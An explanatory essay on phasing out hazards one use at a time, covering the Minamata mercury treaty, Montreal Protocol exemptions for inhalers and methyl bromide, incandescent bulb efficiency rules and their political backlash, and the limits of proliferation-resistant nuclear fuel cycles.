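Governments can ban a hazard one use at a time, starting with the uses that already have substitutes. The Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury adopted in 2013, takes this approach. Mercury damages the brain and nerves, especially in unborn children, and can travel long distances through the air. The treaty is named after a Japanese city where a chemical factory discharged mercury into the sea and poisoned people who ate the fish.

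### Two lists and a ten-year limit

UNEP's *Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2013) has one list for products that contain mercury and another for industrial processes that use it. Most entries have their own phase-out date. After a product's date, countries must not let anyone make, import or export it, though people may keep any they already own. Any country can propose adding a product or process to the lists, but it must supply information on the cost, availability and risks of the mercury-free alternatives.

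A country that cannot meet a phase-out date can register an exemption when it joins the treaty, or when a new entry takes effect for it. It has to explain why it needs the exemption but does not need approval. The exemption lasts up to five years, and the parties may extend it once, for up to five more. No exemption can continue more than ten years after the phase-out date.

The table gives rough estimates of how ready the main substitutes were in 2013, using the four stages.

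| Use of mercury | Substitute and its stage in 2013 | Rule in 2013 | Rule since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most batteries | Mercury-free batteries, 4 | Ban after 2020 | Same, with button cells added after 2025 |
| Thermometers | Digital thermometers, 3 | Ban after 2020 | Same |
| Fluorescent lamps | LED lamps, early 3 | Limits on mercury per lamp | Ban on general lighting, in steps up to 2027 |
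| Dental amalgam | Resin and glass-based fillings, 3 | Phase-down without a date | Ban after 2034, with an exception |
| Vinyl chloride from coal | Gold catalysts, 2 | Ban five years after a finding of feasibility | Same, with no finding yet |
| Small-scale gold mining | Several methods, 2 to 3 depending on the ore | Reduce, and eliminate "where feasible" | Same |

### Batteries and thermometers

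By 2013, mercury-free batteries worked in the same torches as batteries containing mercury. Small button cells were harder to make without mercury, so the Minamata Convention at first allowed some types that contained less than 2 per cent mercury. In 2023 the parties agreed to end this exemption in 2025. Digital thermometers were also widely available by 2013, but the treaty exempted high-precision mercury instruments that had no suitable replacement.

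Even so, many countries put off the 2020 deadline. The Minamata Convention's register of exemptions shows that China reserved the right to make clinical thermometers until 2025, while India and Ghana exempted every product on the list. In November 2025 Bangladesh, India and Thailand asked for another five years for some products. *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the parties' sixth meeting, reports that several delegates doubted whether the requests met the treaty's requirements. The parties granted all three requests, and India may make and export mercury thermometers until 2030.

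Some countries were slow to switch even when a good substitute existed. The parties' review did little to shorten the delay, but the ten-year limit will probably do more.

### Fluorescent lamps

LED lamps were on sale in 2013 but still expensive, so the Minamata Convention only limited the mercury in each fluorescent lamp. Manufacturers could keep selling small compact lamps that contained no more than 5 milligrams of mercury. Zoï Environment Network (2024), a Geneva non-profit, explains that the parties ban more products as mercury-free alternatives become feasible, and lamps followed this pattern.

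In 2022 the parties to the Minamata Convention agreed to end one common type of compact fluorescent lamp after 2025. They could not agree on long tubes, and their decision, *MC-4/3*, left 2025, 2027 and 2030 as possible end dates for some of them. A year later they chose 2026 or 2027, depending on the type, for the remaining lamps used in general lighting. According to CLASP's *Global Leaders Agree to Full Phase-Out of Fluorescent Lighting*, LEDs are about 40 per cent more efficient than fluorescents, so most buyers would save money by switching.

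The treaty probably had little to do with the improvement in LEDs. Manufacturers were already competing to sell lamps that used less electricity, and compact fluorescents had earlier met the same demand as replacements for incandescent household bulbs. The ban came after LEDs were available as a substitute and mainly set a date for completing the switch.

### Dental amalgam

Dentists have used amalgam, a mixture of mercury with silver and other metals, in fillings for over 150 years. Resin and glass-based fillings were widely available in 2013, but they often cost more and take longer to fit. Cochrane reviewers found in 2021, from limited evidence, that resin fillings in back teeth failed nearly twice as often as amalgam ones.

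The 2013 treaty therefore asked countries only to take at least two of nine listed measures, such as training dentists in the alternatives. In 2022 the parties added restrictions on loose mercury in dental surgeries and on amalgam for children under 15 and pregnant women. African countries wanted a complete phase-out, but the parties could not agree on one in 2023, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 October* (2023) records.

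At the 2025 meeting, the African group proposed 2030 as the phase-out date for dental amalgam, with support from the United States and the European Union. African delegates feared that their countries would become a dumping ground for amalgam waste. Britain, Iran and Singapore worried about the cost to their public dental services. In the final talks, all but two parties accepted 2030. One insisted on 2034 and the other wanted no date. Only the party that wanted no date gave way, so the meeting settled on 2034.

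The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/3* (2025) makes an exception where a dentist considers amalgam necessary for a patient. FDI World Dental Federation's *COP6 decision on dental amalgam secures an equity-focused, patient-centred approach* (2025) credits lobbying by dental organisations for the later phase-out date and the exception. Because individual dentists decide when amalgam is necessary, the exception could cover a few difficult fillings or a large share of all fillings. The parties will review whether the exception is still needed at their twelfth meeting.

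About 50 countries, including all EU members, had already phased out amalgam, according to Global Health NOW's *Movement to Phase-Out Mercury in Dental Fillings Notches a Win* (2025). This suggests the alternatives were good enough for most patients well before 2034, at least where health systems could pay for them.

### Vinyl chloride

Most of the world makes vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC, from ethylene, a product of oil or gas, without using mercury. China has far more coal than oil, and many of its factories make vinyl chloride from coal-based acetylene with a mercury catalyst. The Minamata Convention's *Information on the economic and technical feasibility of mercury-free catalyst* (2025) compiles evidence from governments and organisations about whether these factories could stop using mercury. The Zero Mercury Working Group, a campaign network, estimates in it that the industry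 used 670 to 790 tonnes of mercury a year in 2019–2020, about a quarter of world consumption.

The treaty required countries to halve the mercury used per tonne of vinyl chloride by 2020, and prohibited mercury in new plants. In existing plants, countries must stop using mercury five years after the parties establish that "mercury-free catalysts based on existing processes have become technically and economically feasible". This availability condition is like the one for unleaded aviation fuel in California.

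The chemist Graham Hutchings predicted in 1985 that gold would make a good catalyst for this reaction. Switzerland says in its submission that research papers and patents on mercury-free catalysts have increased tenfold since 2013. It names two Chinese companies that make vinyl chloride without mercury, with a combined capacity of a million tonnes a year, and says that gold and copper catalysts are on sale in commercial quantities. The United States estimates that about 7 per cent of acetylene-based capacity in China and India uses gold catalysts. The ban on mercury in new plants probably encouraged this work, because a company that wanted to build a coal-based plant had to find another catalyst.

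Factories that switch to gold catalysts have to dry their gases more thoroughly, run hotter and alter their equipment. The UN Industrial Development Organization tested gold and copper catalysts in four Chinese factories and reported corrosion, clumping and unresolved questions about cost. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, objected that nobody had published the test data and that the project had consulted only Chinese industry, officials and their chosen experts.

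China says the alternatives are not yet economically feasible. It puts the cost of refitting the industry at more than 10 billion yuan and notes that gold costs about 500 times as much as mercury. The comparison of prices is misleading, because a factory needs much less gold:

- By the American estimate, the catalyst for each tonne of yearly capacity contains a third of a gram of gold, worth about 250 yuan at China's price. China says 15 to 20 per cent may be lost over the catalyst's life, or 38 to 50 yuan.
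- Chinese factories use up to 49 grams of mercury per tonne, worth about 71 yuan, though recyclers recover some of it.
- Spread over 22 million tonnes of capacity and ten years, a 10 billion yuan refit costs about 45 yuan a tonne before interest.

PVC sold for roughly 5,000 yuan a tonne in early 2025. The calculation suggests that the price of gold is a weak reason to call the catalyst infeasible. It does not prove that using the catalyst is cheap, because it leaves out the cost of making it and of other changes to the factories. The cost of refitting is a better reason to call the catalyst infeasible, particularly for factories that make little profit.

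In November 2025 the EU, Norway and the United States proposed that the parties to the Minamata Convention declare the alternatives feasible, which would have ended mercury use in about five years. China objected. The parties have never agreed whether they may vote on such questions, so they decide by consensus and one country can block a finding. *Decision MC-6/5* (2025) records the lack of consensus and postpones the matter to the next meeting, in June 2027.

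The parties also have no independent judgement on whether mercury-free production is feasible. The Minamata Convention secretariat's study, *Consideration of the feasibility of mercury-free alternatives for manufacturing vinyl chloride monomer* (2025), only summarises the competing claims, although Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that it found ethylene-based production feasible. The study leaves the decision to the parties, one of which still has about 70 factories using mercury.

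The same kind of condition has worked for sodium and potassium methylate, chemicals used to make biodiesel. In 2023 the parties agreed that producing them without mercury was feasible, so the Minamata Convention's *Adopted amendments to annexes A and B* bans the use of mercury in their production from 2028. The EU, an important producer, had already set that deadline in its own law, so it had nothing to gain by blocking the finding.

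A separate rule may push vinyl chloride factories to stop using mercury. Countries must close their mercury mines within 15 years of joining the treaty, so China must close its mines by 2032. A finding in June 2027 would end the factories' mercury use at about the time the mines close. Without a finding, the factories could continue with recycled mercury.

### Small-scale gold mining

Millions of people in poorer countries mine gold by hand or with simple machines. Many mix crushed ore with mercury, which sticks to the gold, and then burn the mercury off. UNEP's 2018 global assessment estimated that this kind of mining was the largest single source of mercury emitted to the air by human activity in 2015, at about 840 tonnes, or roughly 38 per cent of the total.

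The treaty nevertheless sets no end date. It requires countries to "reduce, and where feasible eliminate" the use of mercury. A country with more than insignificant mining of this kind must also write a national action plan that includes steps to end the worst practices, such as mixing mercury with all the ore instead of a small concentrate, or burning it off in homes. Many small mines are remote or illegal, which makes them harder to inspect than a battery factory, and a sudden ban could take away the miners' main income or drive them further out of sight.

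Miners can extract gold without mercury. They can use sluices, shaking tables or centrifuges to separate the heavy gold from lighter rock, then melt the concentrate with borax, a mineral that helps separate the gold from the remaining impurities. Cyanide often recovers more gold, but it is also poisonous and requires skill and expensive equipment. None of these methods suits every ore.

Mercury lets one person with a pan turn ore into saleable gold the same day. A shaking table can cost thousands of dollars, and a miner without a licence can rarely get a loan. Gold buyers may also supply mercury on credit and expect the gold in return.

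Raising the price of mercury would do little to reduce its use in gold mining. At the prices China reports, a miner who uses two grams of mercury to obtain a gram of gold spends about 0.4 per cent of the gold's value on mercury. Miners in remote places pay more, but even at ten times the price, mercury would cost only 4 per cent of the gold's value. A restriction on supply would have to make mercury hard to find, as well as more expensive. High gold prices and criminal groups make this more difficult.

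IPEN (2025), a network of environmental groups, wants to ban mercury in gold mining from 2032. It argues that permitting mercury suggests that miners need it, which encourages governments to tolerate its use. A date might help governments and donors plan, but a legal ban alone is not enough. Miners in the Philippines kept using mercury after the country banned it in small-scale mining in 2012.

### Inhalers and strawberries

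The Montreal Protocol set a date for ending production, and anyone who needed more time for a use without a substitute had to ask for an exemption. If the parties could not agree, the user got no exemption, whereas in the vinyl chloride case the factory can keep operating without an agreement.

After rich countries stopped other CFC production in 1996, the main essential-use exemption was for asthma inhalers. Governments requested exemptions, a panel of technical and medical experts assessed the requests, and the parties set an amount for each country. Companies introduced inhalers with HFC-134a in the mid-1990s, but each drug needed its own tests and approval. The exempted amounts fell from several thousand tonnes a year in the late 1990s to under 200 tonnes in 2015, all for China, and then to zero.

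In 2002, the US Food and Drug Administration set tests for replacing a CFC inhaler. The replacement had to contain the same drug, treat the same illness and be about as convenient. There also had to be enough supply, adequate evidence from American patients who had used it, and suitable treatment for every group of patients. These tests were more specific than "technically and economically feasible", and the agency could apply them without the companies' consent. The tests did not guarantee a low price. The United States banned CFC inhalers for albuterol, the most common asthma drug, after 2008, and the average amount insured patients paid per prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25. Patents on the new inhalers kept cheaper copies off the market for years.

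Methyl bromide was harder to replace. Farmers injected this gas into soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Rich countries agreed to stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses. To qualify, a government had to show that growers had no feasible alternative and that losing the gas would cause "significant market disruption". It also had to show that it was trying to develop substitutes. An expert committee reviewed the requests and often recommended smaller amounts than governments requested, but much of its evidence on costs came from the growers.

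These are the amounts the parties allowed for the United States, the largest user:

| Year | Tonnes | Share of 1991 use |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

The first exemption was larger than the 30 per cent that the phase-out schedule had allowed the country in 2004, though part of it came from stocks. Nearly all of the last exemption was for strawberries. Strawberry growers could use other fumigants, but California limited how much of one leading alternative they could apply in each area because it was also toxic. The maker of methyl iodide, another alternative, withdrew it in 2012 after protests over its safety.

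Annual reviews reduced the exemptions to almost nothing over more than a decade. But the treaty never limited the use of methyl bromide to kill pests in traded goods. Countries still use roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for this, more than the first American exemption for crops.

### Does the largest harm come last?

Listing uses separately helped governments agree quickly. They negotiated the mercury treaty between June 2010 and January 2013, then tightened it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. China joined even though it has the most to lose from a ban on mercury in vinyl chloride production. It might have refused a treaty that set one date for all uses, although nobody tested this.

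The drawback of this method is that the treaty sets no end date for two of the largest uses of mercury, gold mining and existing vinyl chloride factories. Some of the delay is reasonable where substitutes are poor. But countries where many factories or livelihoods depended on mercury also had the strongest reasons to resist an end date, and for vinyl chloride, one such country could block the finding that would start the ban.

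The smaller bans could still help reduce mercury use in gold mining. Each legal use gives traders a reason to ship mercury, which they can divert to miners, and closing the mercury mines would reduce the supply further. Zero Mercury Working Group (2025) links the vinyl chloride decision to illegal trade for this reason. However, the treaty's trade rules cover the metal but not most mercury compounds, so a smuggler could ship a compound and turn it back into metal. In 2025 the parties set up an expert group to consider controls on compounds.

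## Why did people resist the replacement of incandescent bulbs?

When governments began to restrict incandescent bulbs, the main substitute was the compact fluorescent lamp, which the mercury treaty is now phasing out. An incandescent bulb heats a thin wire until it glows, and most of the electricity becomes heat. Households don't see the harm, which comes from generating the wasted electricity, but they do notice the replacement bulb. Few drivers could tell unleaded petrol from leaded, whereas many people could recognise a fluorescent bulb at a glance, and some hated it.

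### How the rules worked

Most so-called bulb bans are minimum efficiency standards that ordinary incandescent bulbs cannot meet. Regulators measure efficiency in lumens, a unit of light, per watt of electricity. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 244/2009* (2009) set a maximum wattage for each level of brightness. It removed the brightest clear incandescent bulbs in September 2009 and the dimmest in September 2012. For a bulb of about 700 lumens, the output of a European 60-watt bulb, its formulas give these limits:

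| From | Clear bulb | Frosted bulb |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 63 watts | 14 watts |
| September 2011 | 46 watts | 14 watts |
| September 2018 (originally 2016) | 35 watts | 14 watts |

Halogen bulbs, whose filaments run hotter in a special gas, could meet the limits for clear bulbs until 2018, but no filament bulb could meet the limit for frosted ones. From the first day, Europeans who wanted a new frosted bulb had to choose between a compact fluorescent and a rare and expensive LED, although the regulation's preamble stated that the requirements "should not affect functionality from the user's perspective".

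The American law, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2007, was milder. Between 2012 and 2014, it lowered the maximum power to 72 watts for a bulb as bright as the old 100-watt bulb, and to 43 watts for one as bright as the old 60-watt bulb. Both clear and frosted halogen bulbs could meet these limits.

Philips and other large manufacturers supported the law. Some states had begun to write their own rules, and companies preferred a single national standard. They also earned little on incandescent bulbs and, like DuPont with CFCs, could expect to earn more on the substitutes.

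### The substitutes, then and now

*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) puts the cost of 8,000 hours of light, or about eight years' use, at $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a compact fluorescent. The table extends the paper's method to halogens and LEDs, with electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The halogen and LED prices are rough estimates.

| Bulb of about 800 lumens | Watts | Lumens per watt | Price per bulb | Bulbs needed | Electricity | Total |
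|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent | 60 | 13 | $1 | 8 | $48 | $56 |
| Halogen, 2012 | 43 | 19 | $2 | 8 | $34 | $50 |
| Compact fluorescent, 2012 | 15 | 53 | $4 | 1 | $12 | $16 |
| LED, 2012 | 12.5 | 64 | $25 | 1 | $10 | $35 |
| LED, now | 9 | 89 | $2 | 1 | $7 | $9 |

At 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, closer to recent American prices, the incandescent bulbs would cost about $90 and today's LED about $14. An LED bought in 2012 took more than four years to pay for itself.

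The bulbs also differed in ways that do not appear on an electricity bill:

| | Colour | Warm-up | Dimming | Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halogen | Almost the same as incandescent | None | Yes | None |
| Compact fluorescent | Uneven spectrum that can make colours look wrong | Up to a minute or more | Not in most models | A few milligrams |
| LED, 2012 | Close to incandescent in the better models | None | Some models, often with flicker | None |
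| LED, now | Wide choice, including close matches | None | Many models, though old dimmers can cause flicker | None |

Halogens were therefore at stage four because they were drop-in substitutes, but they saved little energy. Compact fluorescents saved much more, but they were at stage three because people had to put up with their faults. LEDs had barely reached stage three. In 2012, Americans bought about 1.5 billion incandescent bulbs, 300 million compact fluorescents and 23 million LEDs.

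### Stockpiles, Heatballs and spending bills

Shoppers in Germany and elsewhere stocked up on incandescent bulbs before the first European deadline. Others found bulbs that the rules did not cover, since the European regulation exempted special-purpose lamps if the packaging stated that they were unsuitable for lighting household rooms. A "rough-service" bulb for workshops might differ from an ordinary one only in its extra filament supports, and hardware shops sold it to anyone. Siegfried Rotthäuser, a German engineer, tried to provoke debate about the regulation by selling incandescent bulbs online as "Heatballs", small heaters at €1.69 each, but the authorities soon stopped him.

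The US Congress had expected relabelling, so its law required the Department of Energy (DOE) to track sales of exempt bulbs and restrict any type whose sales rose far above forecast. Sales of rough-service and vibration-service bulbs exceeded forecasts by that much. From January 2018, manufacturers could sell these bulbs only in single packs and at 40 watts or less, according to LightNOW's *DOE Triggers Incandescent Backstop Rule (correcting previous article)* (2018).

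American opponents also tried to repeal the law, with bills such as the Light Bulb Freedom of Choice Act. In July 2011 the House of Representatives voted 233 to 193 for the Better Use of Light Bulbs Act, but the bill failed because its sponsors had used a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. That December, Congress passed a rider forbidding DOE to spend money on enforcing the new limits, and renewed it until 2017. The limits stayed in law, and the big manufacturers, which had already converted their factories, largely complied.

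The rider may have helped bring about a stricter rule. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program Definitions for General Service Lamps* (2022) explains that Congress had told the department to start a review by 2014 and to consider a minimum of 45 lumens per watt. If the department did not finish an adequate rule in time, that minimum would apply to sales from 2020. The department believed the rider prevented it from analysing incandescent bulbs, and it never completed the review.

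LightNOW (2019) reported that in September 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, DOE cancelled a plan to cover more types of bulb and indicated that the minimum of 45 lumens per watt would not take effect automatically. The Biden administration reversed both decisions in 2022. From August 2023, shops could no longer sell general-purpose bulbs below that minimum, which ruled out halogens too.

### Do buyers misjudge bulbs?

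Supporters of the standards argued that shoppers saw the low price of an incandescent bulb and overlooked the cost of the electricity it used. If so, people who learned the full cost should have switched, and Allcott and Taubinsky tested this in two experiments.

The first experiment surveyed 1,533 people online from a nationally representative American panel. Each had $10 to spend and chose between one compact fluorescent and a pack of four incandescent bulbs, at 15 different pairs of prices. Some then read that eight years of light cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent, and answered a quiz question on the difference. Some of these people also read about the fluorescent's mercury and slow warm-up. A control group read about unrelated matters, such as the number of bulbs in American buildings. Everyone then chose again at the same prices. The researchers turned one of each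 person's choices into a real purchase, so careless answers could cost money.

When the two packages cost the same, about 65 per cent of the control group chose the fluorescent, compared with 77 per cent of those who had read about costs. Nearly a quarter of the informed buyers still preferred incandescent bulbs. Reading about costs raised the amount people would pay for the fluorescent by an average of $2.30, far less than the $40 it would save them. The warnings about mercury and warm-up made no clear difference.

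For the second experiment, researchers approached 1,561 shoppers in four large home-improvement stores in Boston, New York and Washington in 2011, and 1,087 completed a short survey. A random half saw the running costs of the bulbs they planned to buy, and a random half received an extra 20 per cent off compact fluorescents. The discount raised the fluorescents' share of purchases by about 10 percentage points, but the information had no detectable effect. The stores already displayed some information about energy use, which may be why adding more had so little effect.

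Allcott and Taubinsky treated the change in what people would pay as a measure of their mistake. On that basis, the best subsidy for a fluorescent bulb was about $3, which would leave buyers 26 cents better off per package sold. A ban on incandescent bulbs would leave them 44 cents worse off.

All of that loss comes from the roughly 4 per cent of buyers who chose incandescents at $10 over a free fluorescent. Without them, the ban would have produced a gain of 13 cents. The researchers assumed, based on answers to a hypothetical question, that these buyers valued incandescents at $15 more than the fluorescent. If the difference were $10, the lowest figure consistent with their choices, the ban would still produce a loss of about 22 cents.

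The calculation also leaves out climate damage. By Allcott and Taubinsky's figures, a ban's benefits would exceed its costs if buyers' mistakes and all other market failures together came to more than $3.60 a package. Mistakes account for about $2.10 of this. A compact fluorescent saves 360 kilowatt-hours over its life. If generating each kilowatt-hour emits about half a kilogram of carbon dioxide, climate damage of only about $8 a tonne would make up the other $1.50. However, Allcott and Taubinsky point out that electricity prices often include the fixed cost of the network, so households may already pay more for each extra unit than it costs society.

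The modelled ban left buyers only the compact fluorescent. In that respect it resembles the European rule for frosted bulbs more than the American law, under which the determined 4 per cent could have bought halogens. The experiments therefore give a good reason to prefer subsidies when the substitute has obvious faults, but a weaker reason to oppose the limits Congress set.

### Four explanations

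Much of shoppers' reluctance came from the poor quality of the substitutes. About 70 per cent of Americans had at least one compact fluorescent at home, yet in 2010 the bulbs filled only 28 per cent of the sockets that could take them. Many people had evidently tried one and not bought many more. Poor substitutes explain less of the fight in Congress, because the first American limits still allowed the sale of a nearly identical halogen bulb for about a dollar more.

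Some opponents objected to losing the choice, however good the alternatives were. Senator Rand Paul said he supported saving energy but rejected the idea that regulators "know what's best for me". This objection applies less to subsidies, since people can refuse them. American utilities spent $252 million promoting compact fluorescents in 2010, largely through subsidies.

People also had some reason to distrust official claims. The US government estimated that the standards would save consumers $27 billion to $64 billion over 30 years, but this counted lower bills and ignored the drawback of living with light they disliked. The European Commission assumed that people would fail to recycle 80 per cent of compact fluorescents, but expected total mercury emissions to fall because power stations would emit less. That calculation was reasonable, but it would not reassure someone who had just broken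 a bulb at home.

Party politics best explains why the American dispute lasted so long. Fred Upton, a Republican who co-wrote the 2007 bulb provision, backed its repeal in 2011. Federal policy then changed with the party in the White House. In the online experiment, Democrats were willing to pay more for compact fluorescents. Europe had the same substitutes and a stricter rule, but its backlash never led to repeal. The comparison is only suggestive, because a new government in one European country cannot cancel an EU regulation alone.

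### Did better LEDs end the dispute?

LEDs removed most of the practical reasons for resisting the change. Green Building Advisor's *Energy Department Reverses Light Bulb Standards* cites figures from the manufacturers' association showing that LEDs made up roughly 70 per cent of general-purpose bulbs by the time of the 2019 reversal. The association also admitted that no company had built an incandescent bulb that reached 45 lumens per watt. For most uses, LEDs had become good enough for people to switch without a ban. The efficiency rules may have helped by removing the LED's cheapest competitor, but manufacturers were also improving LEDs for phones and televisions.

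In 2024 the US Department of Energy raised the minimum efficiency for the most common bulbs to more than 120 lumens per watt, effective July 2028. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, a coalition that campaigns for efficiency, says a replacement for a 60-watt bulb will then have to use no more than 6.5 watts, which is less than many LEDs on sale when the rule was issued. It also says major manufacturers largely supported the rule.

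The political argument continued anyway. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed an order defending Americans' freedom to choose their light bulbs, but the order changed no standard. In May, Senator Mike Lee introduced the Liberating Incandescent Technology Act, which would repeal the 45-lumen minimum and the 2024 rule. BillTrack50 lists seven sponsors, all Republicans, and no action since the Senate sent the bill to committee. The 2011 bill had won a majority in the House, so repeal seems to have become a lower priority even for its supporters.

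In July 2026 DOE proposed making future efficiency standards harder to justify, in an announcement titled *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026). Inside Lighting's *DOE Seeks New Path for Future Light Bulb Standards* (2026) notes that the proposal lists light bulbs first among the products people should be free to choose, but leaves every existing bulb standard in place. A new standard would have to cut a product's energy use by 10 per cent or save 2 quadrillion British thermal units (Btu) over 30 years, according to National Law Review's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process*. The 2024 bulb rule would have met this test, since DOE expected it to save 17 per cent and about 4 quadrillion Btu. A later rule might not, because there is much less energy to save when bulbs already use only 6.5 watts.

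DOE had not adopted the proposal by September 2026, and in November *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) described DOE's wider cutbacks as still under consideration. The 45-lumen minimum therefore remains in force at the end of 2026. Federal law generally bars DOE from weakening a standard once it has taken effect (*Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances*, The Spokesman-Review), so a repeal would need an act of Congress. Even a repeal might not bring the old bulbs back in large numbers, because manufacturers have sold or scrapped the machines that wound the filaments (*New Bill Pushes to End Incandescent Light Bulb Ban*, Inside Lighting, 2025).

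## Have safer nuclear fuels limited the spread of weapons material?

LEDs eventually satisfied most people who had liked incandescent bulbs. Some governments with nuclear programmes are harder to satisfy with a safer fuel, because they may want material for weapons as well as electricity.

### Enrichment and reprocessing

Mined uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind of atom that reactors split for energy. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 per cent. Enriched uranium is classed as low-enriched below 20 per cent and as highly enriched uranium (HEU) from 20 per cent upwards. International rules treat HEU as directly usable in weapons.

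Plutonium, the other main weapons material, forms in the fuel of any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium. Spent fuel is so radioactive that thieves would struggle to handle it. Reprocessing separates out the plutonium, which a government can then use in new fuel or weapons. In the once-through cycle, the operator uses the fuel once and stores it without reprocessing it.

Engineers call a reactor or fuel cycle "proliferation-resistant" if its design makes it harder, but not impossible, for a state to use civil material or equipment to make weapons. People also use the term for resistance to theft, which is a different problem because a thief has only what he can carry off, while a government that decides to build weapons owns the plant and has years to do it.

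### The American deferral of 1977

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. American officials began to worry about civil reprocessing everywhere. Five days before the 1976 election, President Gerald Ford suspended the start of a new commercial reprocessing plant, according to a history published by PBS.

His successor went further. Carter (1977), in *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*, deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal money for the plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. As substitutes, he offered other countries guaranteed deliveries of American enriched uranium and research into new fuel cycles that would give nobody direct access to weapons material.

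American power companies already ran their reactors on fresh uranium, the substitute for reprocessed fuel, so to give up reprocessing they only had to find somewhere to keep the spent fuel. This made the restriction politically easy. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* (2002) describes how Carter could promise environmentalists action against the spread of weapons while assuring the industry that he did not oppose nuclear power.

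President Reagan reversed the policy in 1981, but no American company resumed commercial reprocessing. This was mainly because of cost rather than law, as fresh uranium was cheaper than recycled plutonium. *Tribute to Jimmy Carter* (2024), by the South Carolina campaign group SRS Watch, instead credits a continuing prohibition.

### The verdict of 66 countries

Carter also proposed an international study of fuel cycles, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), which ran from October 1977 to February 1980. In *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, Skjoldebrand counts 66 countries and 134 working-group meetings. He coordinated the technical contributions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants.

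The experts examined several ways to make plutonium harder to misuse. A plant could keep it mixed with uranium, leave it radioactive enough to deter thieves, or make it into fuel on the same site so that nobody had to transport it. *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980), a memorandum for American nuclear regulators, reports that the experts found technical measures had a powerful influence on theft but "only a limited influence" on proliferation. They considered inspections more important, and thought institutional arrangements, such as plants owned jointly by several countries, could matter even more.

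The weakness of the technical measures is that the government they are meant to restrain would often be running the plant. An American engineering study, *Proliferation resistance design of a plutonium cycle*, concluded that they could still give other countries time to respond.

The Commission of the European Communities' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) concluded more bluntly that a government's decision to acquire nuclear weapons was essentially political, so the American search for radically new fuel cycles was unlikely to produce the hoped-for results. The Commission had a stake in this conclusion, since France and Britain had reprocessing industries, and it used the findings to defend keeping the plutonium option open. It also said that civil nuclear power was neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to make weapons. That was probably true, but India had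 just used a civil reactor to do so, and Pakistan was building an enrichment plant with designs taken from Europe's civil enrichment industry.

### Why other countries kept reprocessing

INFCE found that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money. The economic case was stronger for breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume and would stretch the world's uranium much further, but it depended on uranium becoming scarce. The study used national forecasts of 850 to 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity outside the communist countries by 2000. *INFCE Status Report* (1979), an internal American scorecard, called the growth forecasts grossly exaggerated. In 2000 the whole world had about 350 gigawatts.

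Some governments also valued reprocessing because it made them less dependent on foreign fuel. They had reason to worry about relying on the United States, which stopped taking new orders for enrichment in 1974 because its plants were fully booked. Its customers also needed American consent to reprocess fuel it had supplied, and according to Hanrahan they feared that suppliers would use such powers arbitrarily. Carter was offering guaranteed fuel as a substitute for national plants, but this could work only if customers trusted the supplier.

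Keeny's *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* argues that events proved Carter right, and on the economics they have. Britain stopped reprocessing in 2022 with about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium in store, and decided in 2025 to turn it into a stable form for disposal. Japan began building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and in 2024 postponed its completion for the 27th time. But Carter hoped to persuade other governments in time to prevent such stockpiles, and the main reprocessing countries carried on for decades.

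Pressure achieved more than persuasion when the buyer was a weaker state. Under American pressure, South Korea gave up plans to buy a French reprocessing plant in 1976, and France withdrew from a similar sale to Pakistan in 1978. Pakistan then relied on uranium enrichment for its first weapons, so blocking the reprocessing route was not enough to stop it.

### Thorium and other resistant designs

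Inventors have often presented a new fuel cycle as the answer to proliferation. The Heritage Foundation's *CIVEX Fuel Cycle* (1978) was subtitled "The Solution to Nuclear Proliferation". CIVEX was a plan to reprocess fuel without ever producing pure plutonium. Nobody built a commercial plant, and the plan would have faced the objection INFCE raised to all such measures.

Thorium has attracted more lasting interest. It cannot sustain a chain reaction, but a reactor can convert it into uranium-233, which can. Supporters say thorium fuel is hard to divert to weapons because the uranium-233 comes with traces of another isotope whose decay products emit penetrating radiation, making the material dangerous to handle and easier to detect. However, uranium-233 can be used in weapons, and the United States exploded a test device containing it in 1955. Diluting it with ordinary uranium makes it much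 less useful for weapons, but the reactor then also produces some plutonium.

Thorium therefore has some protection against theft, but no clear advantage over using low-enriched uranium once and storing the spent fuel. INFCE did not expect commercial thorium reactors before 2000. Thorium reactors are still at stage two, and China is running a small experimental one. Farinelli reviewed the evaluation's technical results and found no new strategy that was particularly desirable for both resisting proliferation and saving uranium.

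### A bank for reactor fuel

INFCE also discussed an international fuel bank, which would sell uranium to a country whose supplier had failed to deliver. The IAEA opened one in Kazakhstan in 2019, after donors including the investor Warren Buffett pledged about $150 million. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a 1,000-megawatt reactor for about three years. As far as is publicly known, no country has bought any.

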